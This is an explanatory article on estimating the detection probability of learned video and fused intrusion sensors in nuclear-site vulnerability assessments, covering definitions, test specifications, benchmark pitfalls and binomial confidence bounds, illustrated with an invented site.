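# Estimating the detection probability of learned intrusion sensors in vulnerability assessments

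## What detection probability means and how assessments use it

A physical protection system is the combination of sensors, barriers, procedures and guards that detects, delays and stops an intruder at a site. Nuclear power plants, research reactors and stores of nuclear material all have one. A vulnerability assessment evaluates how well that system would perform against a defined threat, and where it is weakest. Much of the evaluation is calculation, and one input is the detection probability (PD), the probability that a sensor alarms when a defined intruder crosses its zone under stated conditions. Engineers worked out how to test for PD on microwave links, fence sensors and similar devices. Some newer sensors are learned detectors, which rely wholly or partly on software trained on data to decide when to alarm. One example is a neural network that finds people in video. Assessments also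 require a PD for these sensors, but it is harder to obtain and easier to misread.

In its 2025 technical guidance on evaluating protection systems, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides their work into detection, delay and response. Delay is the time that barriers and distance add to the intruder's task. Response has two measures: the probability that guards reach the intruder before the task is complete, called the probability of interruption (PI), and the probability that they then stop the intruder. According to the IAEA, the main purpose of an evaluation is to determine whether the site meets its security requirements, but it should also expose strengths and weaknesses. The state defines the threat, usually in a document called the design basis threat, which describes the adversary's likely motives, capabilities and tactics.

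Sensor test results go into what the IAEA calls a data library, from which analysts later take the probabilities for their models. People can therefore use a PD without having seen the test behind it, but the number means little without the test conditions. *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors* (Bishop, 2008), a course from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, says that the PD of any sensor depends on the target's size and speed, the way the intruder moves, the hardware and its installation, the sensitivity setting, the weather and the state of maintenance.

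### Sensing, assessment and nuisance alarms

When a sensor alarms, someone has to judge whether an intruder is there, usually an operator who looks at video of the zone. This judgement is called assessment, and US agencies differ on whether "detection" includes it. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), a Sandia presentation on a new kind of perimeter sensor, explains the difference. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, uses "detection" to mean that the sensor alarms, and treats assessment separately. The US Department of Energy calls the sensor's part "sensing" and uses "detection" for sensing and assessment together. The IAEA also includes both, and defines the probability of detection as the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment. From here on, PD follows the NRC's usage and means the probability that the sensor alarms.

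The choice of definition affects the result. Suppose a sensor alarms on 90 of 100 intrusions and operators correctly judge 95% of those alarms. The detection probability is 0.90 under the NRC's definition and 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855, under the Department of Energy's. An analyst who uses 0.90 in a model built on the Department of Energy's definition is assuming that operators judge every alarm correctly.

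An assessor also cannot rely on who published a document to tell which meaning applies. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft revision of its guide to perimeter sensors, in one place describes the capabilities of the detection subsystem as sensing and assessment. Bishop's course defines PD as the likelihood of detecting an adversary in the sensor's zone and, a few slides later, as the product of sensing and assessment. It is safer to check whether the testers recorded an alarm or an alarm that an operator had correctly identified.

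The other figure that describes a sensor is its nuisance alarm rate, the number of alarms per zone per day caused by something other than an intruder, such as weather or animals. Horowitz, following the NRC, separates nuisance alarms, which have a known cause, from false alarms, which have no identifiable cause and may indicate a fault. The NRC's guidance recommends no more than one of each per zone per day. At that limit, a hypothetical site with 30 zones would produce 60 alarms a day, or one every 24 minutes, and a person would have to attend to each.

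PD and the nuisance alarm rate also depend on each other, because most sensors have a sensitivity setting that changes both. A supplier can make either figure look excellent alone. Bishop therefore asks for the nuisance rate "at proper PD".

### Early alarms and multiplied misses

Path analysis calculates the probability that an intruder on a given route will be detected early enough for guards to respond. The IAEA defines a path as a time-ordered series of the adversary's actions and the places where they happen. According to an annex to the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022), an earlier draft of the 2025 guidance, the analyst compares the time the intruder still needs with the time the guards need at each point where a sensor might alarm. The guards' time is counted from the alarm and includes the time to assess it. If the intruder needs longer,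 an alarm there is timely, meaning that guards can still interrupt the intruder. The last timely point on the route is called the critical detection point.

At Eastmere, an invented site, guards arrive four minutes after an alarm. An intruder still needs seven minutes to finish after crossing the fence sensor, five minutes at the yard camera, and ninety seconds at the switch on the building door. Only the fence sensor and the camera contribute to the probability of interruption. The door switch adds nothing, even with a PD of 0.99, because the guards would arrive after the intruder had finished.

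If each of those has a PD of 0.9, each misses one intruder in ten, and the analyst multiplies the misses: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both miss 1 time in 100, so at least one alarms 99 times in 100. This is why layered protection looks so strong on paper. Put the operators back in, at 95% correct assessment for each alarm, and each layer fails with probability 0.145; both then fail about 1 time in 48. The confusion over the word "detection" would have understated the failures at Eastmere by half. (The full formula for PI also covers response times that are themselves uncertain.)

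The analyst repeats the calculation for every credible path and looks for the lowest result. The IAEA measures the design by the probability of interruption on that most vulnerable path. An overstated PD can therefore make the weakest path look sound, so that money for improvements is spent elsewhere.

Multiplying the probabilities relies on two assumptions. The first is that PD is stable, so that one value describes the sensor both on the day of the test and on the day of the attack. The IAEA's annex treats probabilities as fixed values, while it allows delay and response times to vary. It does recognise that performance changes with time of day, weather and operating conditions, and it suggests that analysts enter the lowest value across the conditions or run a separate analysis for each state of the facility. Either remedy works only if the analyst knows which conditions matter. The second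 assumption is that the sensors miss independently, so that a miss by the fence sensor does not change the probability that the camera will miss the same intruder. Without independence the product is wrong, and the error can be large. If the camera at Eastmere missed exactly the intruders that the fence sensor missed, both would miss 1 time in 10.

For sensors with a known physical principle, both assumptions were reasonable. A microwave sensor sends a beam from a transmitter to a receiver, and a body that moves through the beam changes the received signal. An engineer can work out from this what will disturb the sensor and guard against it. The NRC's draft guide gives many such details: the transmitter and receiver need a clear line of sight over flat ground, grass should stay below 10 cm, and rain heavier than 5.6 cm an hour is likely to cause nuisance alarms. A site that follows this guidance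 has some reason to expect its PD to stay about the same from one month to the next.

In *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Yadav, Prescott and colleagues (2019) similarly wrote that the initial PD of a well-chosen, properly installed and maintained sensor is usually above 95%. They also complained that American plants spend more and more time on routine operability tests, which almost always show that the sensor works. Such a test can be as simple as one person walking through the zone, so the results are good evidence that the equipment has not broken down but weaker evidence of how well it detects more difficult crossings.

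Treating sensors as independent also had a physical basis. A taut-wire fence responds to a pull on a wire and a microwave link to movement in a beam, so conditions that impair one need not impair the other. The independence was never exact, because a storm or a power cut can affect both. When one cause makes several sensors fail at once, it is called a common-mode failure. But engineers could list most of the shared causes in advance and guard against them, for instance by installing a backup power supply.

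### How a learned detector turns video into an alarm

A camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames, perhaps ten a second. The software passes each frame to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, were set during training. A typical network outputs boxes on the image, each with a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person. These scores are not guaranteed to be accurate probabilities, so a person may be present in more or fewer than 70% of the boxes that score 0.7.

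A threshold then discards the low scores. Lowering it makes the detector miss fewer people but alarm on more foxes and blown plastic, and raising it does the reverse. The threshold does the same job as the sensitivity setting on an older sensor, and with either sensor, the PD and nuisance alarm rate can describe the same installed detector only if both were measured at the same setting.

In the last stage, tracking, the software links boxes in successive frames that probably show the same object, and it raises an alarm only if the linked boxes satisfy a rule. At Eastmere, a person takes six seconds to cross the camera's zone, which gives 60 frames, and the rule requires a score above the threshold in at least ten of them. This prevents a single odd frame from triggering an alarm. The software can miss a crossing because the scores stay too low or because it fails to link the boxes into one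 track.

A network's success rate on single frames is therefore a poor guide to PD, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. A person who scores low in one frame tends to score low in the next, so the detector misses some crossings entirely. If frames were independent and the network found the person in half of them, fewer than ten successes in 60 would happen less than once in a million crossings, and PD would be close to 1.

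A learned detector can give a person a low score because of how it was trained, a cause of misses that older sensors such as microwave links do not have. Physics also sets limits. In thick fog, or at a distance where a body covers only a few pixels, the image may not contain enough information for any software or human to detect the person. Within those limits, the score depends on training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights until its scores match the labels on a large collection of example images. The network then tends to do well on scenes that resemble those examples, but its behaviour on other scenes is uncertain. It can give a low score to a person whom any operator would spot at once because few of the examples showed people in that posture, in that light or against that background.

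Both assumptions are weaker for learned sensors. An engineer cannot work out from the sensor's principle of operation which conditions will lower PD, as is possible with grass height and rainfall for conventional sensors, and new weights can change PD in every zone overnight without anyone touching a camera. Independence is weaker because cameras that run the same weights share the same gaps in training.

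### Why sites want learned detectors

Nuisance alarms waste money and guards' attention. According to Yadav and colleagues, guards at a power plant who keep responding for nothing become complacent and respond more slowly to real alarms. A troublesome sensor may also stay switched off until it is repaired, with a guard posted in its place. Yadav and colleagues put physical security at about 10% of a US plant's operating and maintenance costs, and cite an earlier Idaho study which found that 63 of 79 plants lost money in 2016. The 10% covers all physical security, mainly guards, so it is only an upper limit on what quieter sensors could save.

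Nuisance alarms can also weaken security, because operators who have dismissed hundreds of alarms caused by animals may dismiss a real one. Sandia National Laboratories' *PPS Design* (2025), a training module for research reactors, treats detection (in the Department of Energy's sense) as a function of the nuisance alarm rate along with sensing, assessment and the time they take. A detector that alarms less often on wildlife could therefore improve the whole system even if its own PD is slightly lower, but measurements are needed to show whether it does.

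Researchers at Sandia were exploring the idea by 2017, when Stubbs, Birch and colleagues published *Physical security assessment with convolutional neural network transfer learning*. They used a type of network designed for images and shortened training by adapting one that was already trained, a technique called transfer learning. Much of the video software then in use compared each frame with a model of the empty background, built up over time. Their network needed no such model and could still find a person who had stopped moving. They studied how test accuracy varied with the amount of training data, and noted that security systems collect suitable data every day, in the form of large volumes of video and operators' verdicts on it. They considered the ability to improve the network through periodic retraining a key advantage, but each retraining also leaves an assessor with a new, untested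 detector.

In 2018, Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues extended the work from single frames to short sequences in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*. They intended the software as a filter between the sensors and the operator. When a conventional sensor alarms, the software classifies the video that led up to the alarm. If it classifies the cause as harmless with high confidence, it logs the event without notifying the operator. If it classifies the cause as an intrusion with high confidence, it alerts the operator. When its confidence is lower, it sends the operator a warning with its best guess.

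The trial used a public library of surveillance video of a fence line, recorded by day and night, in sun and rain, with animals and with people who walked, ran, rolled or carried things. A ready-made image network reduced each frame to a list of numerical features, and two sequence networks then each classified a window of frames as "person" or "background". With the better of two image networks, and a window of ten frames made by taking every fifth frame of the video, the sequence networks were right 93.1% and 92.3% of the time. With the other image network, the figures fell to 86.2% and 88.6%. They acknowledged that none of these results matched the earlier frame-by-frame results.

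Accuracy combines two kinds of error, missed people and alarms on empty scenes, weighted by how many windows of each kind the test contains. An accuracy of 93% therefore does not imply a PD of 0.93. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 windows, 100 of which show a person, a detector could classify 930 correctly and still miss the person in 70 of those 100. Galiardi and colleagues plotted the two error rates separately, which helps. But they made their windows by sliding a fixed-length frame along each video, so several windows came from one recording, and the number of windows is a poor guide to how many separate crossings the network was tested on.

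Their filter also shows how learned software makes sensing harder to separate from assessment. If the fence sensor at Eastmere alarms on 95% of intruders and a filter behind it passes 97% of those alarms, the operator hears of about 92% of intruders. The sensor works correctly for the other 3% of alarms, but the filter discards them before anyone looks, so tests of the sensor alone would not reveal these misses.

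By 2025, Sandia's training module listed video analytics among its examples of exterior intrusion detection, along with microwave, infrared, electric-field and fence-mounted sensors. The term covers both trained networks and older programs that only detect changes in the picture.

American licensing has moved more slowly. Horowitz's April 2026 presentation covers Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), a Sandia algorithm that combines radar, lidar, video and other sensors and uses purposeful movement to distinguish intruders from natural causes of alarms. Horowitz does not say whether any part of DMA was learned from data, but it faces the same regulatory obstacle as a neural network would, because its alarm comes from software that interprets several signals at once. Sandia has tested DMA repeatedly, and Horowitz concludes that a commercial plant could use it for detection and assessment, given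 performance tests and several exemptions from the current rules or approved alternatives to them.

Horowitz still treated the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) as the current guidance for those rules. It sets a target of 90% detection at 95% confidence and limits perimeter zones to 100 metres, but DMA's developers designed it to watch in all directions from one point. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* had already found that the 1997 guide was technically out of date and did not cover new technologies that need different testing. Under the 2023 draft revision, which Horowitz described as forthcoming, the NRC could consider systems still under development after the licensee and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, had tested their performance. Horowitz expects that DMA would probably have to be tested this way segment by segment, because soil,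 sunlight and wind differ along a real perimeter.

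## Defining what is tested: the intruder, the alarm and the software version

A sensor test is a series of crossings in which a person or test target passes through the zone and the tester records a detection or a miss. The assessor estimates PD from these results, so the estimate depends on what counts as a crossing and what counts as a detection. These definitions belong in a written specification completed before testing starts, because someone who has just watched a miss can usually find a reason to exclude it. For DMA, Horowitz recommends starting with a single zone and deciding the method, speed and path of each crossing in advance.

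### The intruder and the movement

The NRC's 1997 guide describes the intruder as a person of at least 35 kg who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls through the perimeter. It gives approximate speeds, such as 5 metres a second for running and 3 centimetres a second for crawling. A training module, Sandia National Laboratories' *Gathering Performance Data* (2010), adds the direction of travel.

A label such as "walker" is not precise enough without a speed. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports trials of DMA in which walkers moved at one foot (0.3 metres) a second. In *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025), walkers move three times as fast.

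An intruder's speed determines how many frames of them a learned detector receives. The yard camera at Eastmere covers a strip 9 metres deep, which someone walking at 1.5 metres a second crosses in 60 frames. At the NRC's speeds, a runner appears in 18 frames and a crawler in 3,000. The ten high-scoring frames needed for an alarm are more than half of the runner's frames but only 1 in 300 of the crawler's. The crawler gives the software far more chances to reach ten, but may look less like the people in its training images. Nobody can tell in advance which movement has the lower PD, so the testers should report the PD for each separately.

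Weight matters for a pressure sensor, but a camera responds to appearance, so the specification also needs height, build and clothing. One infrared sensor test in Sandia's module used a small tester of 4 feet 11 inches (150 cm) and a large one of 6 feet (183 cm). Russell notes in his 2025 plan that 35 kg testers are difficult to find and that the people used will be larger. Larger people cover more pixels, so their results may overstate PD for a small intruder.

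### What counts as an alarm

The specification should name the output that counts as an alarm. This is normally the signal that reaches the operators' alarm station, not a detection box on an engineer's screen. A test at the alarm station covers every stage that could lose a detection, from the camera to the tracking software.

The alarm must also be a response to the person. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical handbook for the NRC's licensees, advises testers of video sensors to confirm that the alarm came from the correct camera and that the box surrounds the intruder. This matters most for slow crossings. Suppose that on a windy day the camera at Eastmere produces nuisance alarms at random, one every five minutes on average. A crawler takes five minutes to cross, so at least one nuisance alarm would occur during 63% of crossings.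 If testers accepted any alarm, a detector that never found a crawler would appear to have a PD of 0.63.

Finally, the test needs a deadline for the alarm. Bowen and colleagues regard two seconds from detection to a picture at the alarm station as generally acceptable. The path analysis sets the outer limit. Guards at Eastmere have only a minute to spare at the yard camera, so an alarm delayed by more than that comes too late for them to interrupt the intruder. A stricter deadline is sensible because the operator needs time to assess the alarm. A deadline is especially important for software that waits on purpose. Russell, Stern and Blemel (2022), in *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"*, describe postponing a decision when more information may arrive as one of the key ideas in DMA. Waiting can prevent nuisance alarms, but without a deadline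 a test would also count alarms that came too late as detections.

### The conditions and the configuration

The test conditions are stated ranges of weather, light, season, terrain, movement and clothing. For a radar trial, Sandia's module sorts the variables into three groups. Testers control some, such as the target's speed and path. They cannot control others, such as weather and foliage. The rest stay fixed, such as mounting height and the number of consecutive radar hits needed for an alarm. The same groups work for a learned detector, but the variables in them differ. The radar list omits clothing and daylight, which make little difference to radar but can determine whether a camera's software detects a person.

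A site may choose a narrow claim. If the claim excludes snow on the ground, the assessment has no PD for days with snow cover, and the analyst has to rely on other sensors or patrols.

The configuration is everything between the scene and the alarm that someone could change. In its 1997 guide, the NRC already asked plants to record adjustable settings and justify later changes. For a learned detector, the record is longer and includes some settings that look trivial, such as video compression. According to Bowen and colleagues, compression above about 20% begins to remove significant detail, first at the far end of the view, where a person already covers few pixels. Some products also need calibration, in which a person stands at three or four distances and an operator enters how tall people appear at each.

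A supplier can issue new weights under the same product name, so the name does not identify the software. The assessor can instead record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short string computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the file does. If the hash on the site's server matches the one in the test record, the weights are the same. The record should also include the server's workload, because a computer that serves 30 cameras may skip every other frame when it is busy. At Eastmere, that would leave 30 frames of a walker instead of 60, while the rule still requires ten.

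The assessor at Eastmere might write this specification for the yard camera:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intruder | One adult, 150 to 185 cm tall, in dark, pale or patterned clothing |
| Movement | Walking at 1.5 m/s, running at 5 m/s and crawling at 0.03 m/s, on marked paths |
| Detection | A signal at the alarm station, with the box on the person |
| Deadline | Two seconds after the person leaves the zone |
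| Conditions | Day and floodlit night, dry or raining, without fog or lying snow |
| Camera | Model, lens, position, focus, compression, ten frames a second |
| Software | Hash of the weights, threshold of 0.6, ten frames in one track, normal server load |

### Why benchmark scores are not PD

Suppliers often describe a detector by its scores on a benchmark, a standard collection of labelled images. Recall per frame is the share of the people in the images that the network finds at a given threshold. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain a person. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve in one number. Mean average precision is the mean of this number over all object classes in the benchmark, which may include cars and dogs, and often over several standards for how tightly a box must fit.

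None of these scores is calculated per crossing. Mean average precision combines results across many confidence thresholds, whereas an installed detector has to run at one. It also penalises loosely fitting boxes, which could still raise a valid alarm.

Recall per frame does not determine the probability of detection (PD) for a crossing, because successive frames are nearly identical and misses cluster in the same crossings. Suppose the network detects a person in half of all frames, a crossing lasts 20 frames, and a single detection raises the alarm. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. In the extreme case of clustering, the network detects half of the people in every frame of their crossings and the other half in none, so PD is only 0.5 with the same 50% recall per frame.

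Real detectors fall between these extremes. Let r be the recall for a crossing, and suppose that r varies between crossings but that frames within a crossing are otherwise independent. The probability of missing all n frames is then the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all crossings. Because that curve bends upwards, any variation in r makes this probability larger than the value calculated from the average recall. If r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, its average is still 50%, but the detector misses 1 crossing in 21.

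Eastmere's stricter rule requires ten successes in 60 frames. With the same spread of r, the sensor would miss 10 of 61 crossings, or about 16%. Without an assumption about the spread, a recall of 50% leaves PD very uncertain. PD would be 1 if the detector found every walker in exactly 30 frames, but 0.41 if it found 41% of walkers in all 60 frames and the rest in only nine, one too few for an alarm. Both calculations assume that the tracking software links every box correctly.

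Benchmark scores can still help a site choose which products to try, and frame-by-frame records are useful in the trial itself. Sandia's module distinguishes yes-or-no results from signal measurements, which also show the margin by which a sensor passed. At Eastmere, a crossing with 11 high-scoring frames and one with 55 both count as detections, but the first was nearly missed. If many detections are that narrow, a small change in the scene could lower PD considerably.

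### One threshold for PD and nuisance alarms

Video makes it possible to study the threshold without repeating the crossings. Suppose the assessor at Eastmere records 200 crossings and 30 days of ordinary activity, then replays both through the detector at four thresholds, with the same compression as in normal service. The invented results are:

| Threshold | Crossings detected | Nuisance alarms per day |
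|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 196 of 200 (98%) | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 188 of 200 (94%) | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 182 of 200 (91%) | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 150 of 200 (75%) | 0.1 |

No single threshold achieves both 98% detection and one nuisance alarm every ten days, although a brochure could truthfully quote both figures by taking them from different settings. Sandia's module recommends the lowest sensitivity that provides the required performance, which for a learned detector means the highest threshold that does so. If Eastmere needs at least 90% detection and no more than one nuisance alarm a day, only a threshold of 0.6 meets both requirements, and by a narrow margin, before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

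The assessor should then measure PD at the 0.6 threshold with new crossings. The threshold that did best on one set of crossings did so partly by luck, so the original 91% is likely to be slightly too high.

Some systems change their own settings. The radar in Sandia's example had a rain setting to reduce nuisance alarms, and a learned detector might use a higher threshold at night. Each mode needs its own PD and nuisance alarm rate, measured in the conditions in which the site uses it. If testers switch off the rain setting for the test crossings and operators switch it on for the next storm, the PD in the assessment does not apply during that storm.

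Nuisance alarm rates also take longer than a day or two to measure. One of the DMA trials that Russell reported in 2026 had a collection period of 28 hours. If alarms came at random, a zone averaging one a day would have none in 28 hours about 31% of the time. The NRC's 1997 guide recommends collecting data for the first year after installation, because nuisance alarm rates depend so much on the location and the type of sensor. Few sites could wait a year before relying on a sensor, but they can treat the rate measured in the first weeks as provisional.

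### Deliberate Motion Analytics and the word "AI"

Even deciding what to freeze is harder for a fused system. DMA takes reports from radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), cameras and other sensors, and combines those that are close together in space and time into tracks. It then examines each track's position, path and speed, and raises an alarm if the movement looks deliberate. Blemel (2024) says in *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction* that the developers first built DMA to filter out nuisance and false alarms.

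DMA can be very effective at filtering out nuisance alarms. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) described a rainy day on which radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms and DMA produced no nuisance alarms. That result alone does not measure PD, since a filter that blocked everything would have done as well. The evidence on PD comes from separate crossings, such as one of the trials that Russell reported in 2026, in which all 35 walkers were detected.

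Much of DMA consists of established methods for tracking and for reasoning with probabilities:

- A Kalman filter predicts where an object will be next from its estimated position and speed, then corrects the estimate when a new report arrives. The correction is larger when the report is more reliable than the prediction.
- Multi-hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations of the reports open at once. A new radar hit might continue an existing track, start another or be caused by rain, and later reports make some of these explanations more probable than others.
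- A dynamic Bayesian network links things that the sensors cannot observe directly, such as whether the object is a person or an animal, to a series of observations. It updates the probability of each possibility as observations arrive.

None of these methods has to be trained. Engineers can set the probabilities by hand or estimate them from data, so a method described as "Bayesian" may or may not have been trained. Russell and colleagues listed machine learning alongside these methods in 2022 but did not say what it was used for. Russell's 2026 presentation has "Using AI" in its title and lists Bayesian techniques, clustering (which groups nearby reports) and multi-hypothesis tracking, but does not mention machine learning. Blemel calls the whole system "high-performance artificial intelligence (AI) technology". "AI" can describe hand-written rules as well as trained networks, so an assessor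 cannot tell from the label whether DMA is a learned detector.

DMA's inputs may also come from learned components. The testbed in Russell's 2025 plan includes a thermal camera with video analytics from Evolon, and the plan does not specify whether that software was trained. If it was, the fused system is partly a learned detector, even if every rule inside DMA was written by hand. The assessor should ask the suppliers which components contain trained weights, what data was used to train them and who can update them.

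The answer affects how far an engineer can reason about untested cases. An engineer could read a limit such as a minimum speed directly from a hand-written rule, but not from trained weights. The main test is the same in both cases, because PD depends on the fused alarm. DMA determines when two sensors must agree and when one is enough. If a radar and a camera each detect 90% of intruders and miss independently, requiring both gives a PD of 0.81 and accepting either gives 0.99. If the system switches between these rules, an analyst cannot tell from the sensors' separate PDs alone which figure is closer to the system's PD.

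The specification therefore has to record the version of DMA and of every input. When Russell wrote the plan, most of DMA was still development code in Python, and the team intended to move it to a more robust language such as C++ or Rust. Results from the Python version apply to the prototype, so the rewritten product will need its own tests.

### When a test target replaces a person

Crawling through a zone dozens of times is exhausting, and people crawl differently, so testers of microwave sensors and radar often drag a 12-inch (30 cm) aluminium sphere across the zone instead. Radar cross-section, expressed as an area, measures how strongly an object reflects radar back to the receiver. For a metal sphere much larger than the wavelength, it equals the area of a disc of the same diameter, here 0.07 square metres. Russell's plan estimates 0.1 square metres for a person crawling on their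 belly and 0.3 for one on hands and knees. The sphere reflects less than either, so a radar that detects it reliably should also detect the crawlers.

The sphere also has the same radar cross-section from every direction, which makes the results more repeatable. But Bowen and colleagues warn that dents increase the cross-section, and they suggest supplementing the sphere tests with some real crawls by a small person. They describe the sphere as equivalent to an intruder's cross-section "at microwave frequencies", and it is not equivalent in other respects.

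Russell's plan uses the sphere to represent crawlers, jumpers and rollers in baseline tests of a system that also includes lidar and a thermal camera. On camera, the sphere appears as a shiny ball on the end of a cord, with no limbs or body heat. There is no reason to expect a network trained on images of people to give it a high score. Neither a miss nor an alarm would show whether the network can detect crawlers.

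In a fused system, testing with a sphere could overestimate or underestimate the PD for crawlers. If the radar alone can raise an alarm, the system may detect the sphere in every test without the camera contributing, and the tests do not measure performance in conditions where the system depends on the camera. If an alarm also requires a detection by the camera, the system may miss the sphere but detect a real crawler. The sphere may be adequate for the baseline tests in Russell's plan, which are meant only to confirm that the sensors and the algorithm are working, but it would not be adequate for estimating the whole system's PD for crawlers.

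Mannequins and computer-generated video raise the same problem, but it is less obvious because they look like people to us. Before using one, an assessor should run matched crossings, in which a person and the substitute follow the same path at the same speed in the same light, and compare both the alarms and the scores. Agreement supports using the substitute in similar conditions, but only with the weights tested. New weights could raise the mannequin's score and lower the person's, whereas the sphere's reflection is a physical property that does not depend on the radar's software.

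## How many test crossings are needed

When the assessor at Eastmere replayed 200 recorded crossings at a threshold of 0.6, the yard camera's software detected 182 of them, or 91%. Another 200 crossings would probably have given a slightly different percentage by chance. Assessors therefore report a lower confidence bound, the lowest PD compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence, usually 95%. For 182 detections in 200 crossings the bound is 87%, so the trial does not show that the camera reaches the 90% that Eastmere needs.

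A training text from Sandia National Laboratories (2015) uses "PD" for the bound itself. Under that definition, a sensor's PD tends to rise with longer testing, even though the sensor has not changed. It is clearer to treat PD as a property of the sensor and the bound as how much of it a test has demonstrated.

### When the sensor detects every crossing

If a sensor has a PD of p and the crossings are independent, the probability that it detects n crossings in a row is p^n. A sensor with a PD of 0.90 detects 10 in a row 35% of the time, 20 in a row 12% of the time, and 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time.

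This gives the assessor an argument. If a sensor has just detected 29 crossings out of 29, then either its PD is above 0.90 or something has happened that had less than a 1 in 20 chance. In general, n detections in n crossings show a PD of at least p at confidence 1 − α when

p^n ≤ α

Here α is the accepted risk of passing a sensor whose PD is too low, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives the number of crossings, n ≥ ln α / ln p. For a PD of 0.90, ln 0.05 / ln 0.90 is 28.4, so 29 crossings are needed.

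After n crossings without a miss, the lower bound on the detection probability is α^(1/n), or 0.905 for 30 crossings at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 1 − 3/n is a good approximation because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. Both formulas assume that the crossings are independent, and 30 crossings by one person on one afternoon may give only as much information as far fewer independent crossings.

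"95% confidence" describes the test procedure. If assessors tested many sensors this way, the bound would exceed the true PD in at most 5% of the tests. The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the PD is above the bound. Engineers often write the PD and confidence level together, as 0.90/0.95. The slash only separates the two numbers, although Russell's 2025 plan describes the probability of sensing as "divided by the confidence level".

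### When the sensor misses some crossings

If the sensor misses x of n crossings, the lower bound is the value of p at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)^i p^(n − i) = α, summed from i = 0 to i = x

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n crossings are misses. With no misses, the sum has one term and the equation reduces to p^n = α. With one miss, the sum has two terms, p^n and n(1 − p)p^(n − 1). At 46 crossings and a PD of 0.90, these are 0.008 and 0.040. Their total, 0.048, is under 0.05, so 45 detections in 46 crossings are enough to show a PD of 0.90.

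Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson method, after the two people who published it in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when misses are few. Leber and Pibida (2020), in *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems*, used it to work out how long a test must be. Their subject was false alarms, but the mathematics is the same if a miss takes the place of a false alarm. At 95% confidence, their figures become:

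| PD to be shown | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

Cutting the permitted miss rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many crossings. Someone who crawls through the zone at Eastmere needs five minutes, so 299 crawls would take 25 hours and 2,995 would take 250, without counting rests. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer crossings than raising the PD. Showing a PD of 0.90 takes 29 crossings without a miss at 95% confidence and 44 at 99%. The Sandia training text warns that salesmen often quote a PD of 0.97. A buyer can use the formula to work out what evidence to ask for, which at 95% confidence is 99 crossings without a miss, or the equivalent with misses.

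A single miss also lowers the bound substantially, from 0.905 for 30 detections out of 30 to 0.851 for 29 out of 30. Leber and Pibida warn that if a tester accepts one failure in 30, a system that just falls short of the 90% requirement has an 18% chance of passing, well above the 5% that the tester intended.

The assessor must choose the number of crossings and the number of permitted misses before the first crossing and keep to them. Suppose an assessor plans 29 crossings without a miss, sees one miss and continues to 46, because 45 out of 46 is also in the table. A sensor with a PD of exactly 0.90 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing is 7.2%. Each row of the table is correct on its own, but an assessor who uses one as a fallback for the other cannot claim 95% confidence.

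Assessors can look up these figures instead of calculating them by hand, using Sandia National Laboratories' *Tables for Trials and Failures with PD for Designated Confidence Level*, which is meant for people who test sensors and other protection equipment.

### The NRC's 30-of-30 test

The NRC's target of 90% detection at 95% confidence is a "design goal", which is weaker than a requirement, and plants may use another test method if they document it and the NRC approves it. But the 1997 guide does set out one acceptable test in detail. For each segment of the perimeter, the plant identifies the most vulnerable area and makes 30 crossings there, all of which should produce detections. It repeats the test at least every six months, and also after repairs or any period in which the system was inoperative. (A second option spreads the crossings over a year, one a week.)

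The number 30 comes from binomial tables. Training slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2010) credit tables that Cooke published in 1964, which Russell's plan lists as a report of the US Naval Ordnance Test Station. Strictly, 29 crossings would be enough. Sandia explains in its 2015 text that a PD of 0.9 after 30 successes mainly means that nobody has tested enough to prove a higher one. Among sensors that pass, the test cannot distinguish a PD of 0.91 from one of 0.9999.

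The 30 crossings combine all the movements that apply to the sensor. If testers divide them equally among walking, running, crawling, jumping and rolling, each movement gets six. Six crawls without a miss show only that the PD for crawlers is at least 0.61, at 95% confidence. The NRC advises testers who cannot divide the crossings equally to make more of the movement that is hardest to detect. This helps, but 30 crossings cannot show a PD of 0.90 for each movement. Showing it for all five would take 145 crossings in each segment.

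The criterion is unlikely to change soon. The NRC's web page *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, last updated on 8 September 2026, still lists Revision 3, from 1997, as the latest issued version of the guide. The 2023 draft of Revision 4 keeps the design goal and the 30 crossings but softens one requirement slightly. A system with too many unexplained misses "must be upgraded" under the 1997 text and "should be upgraded" under the draft.

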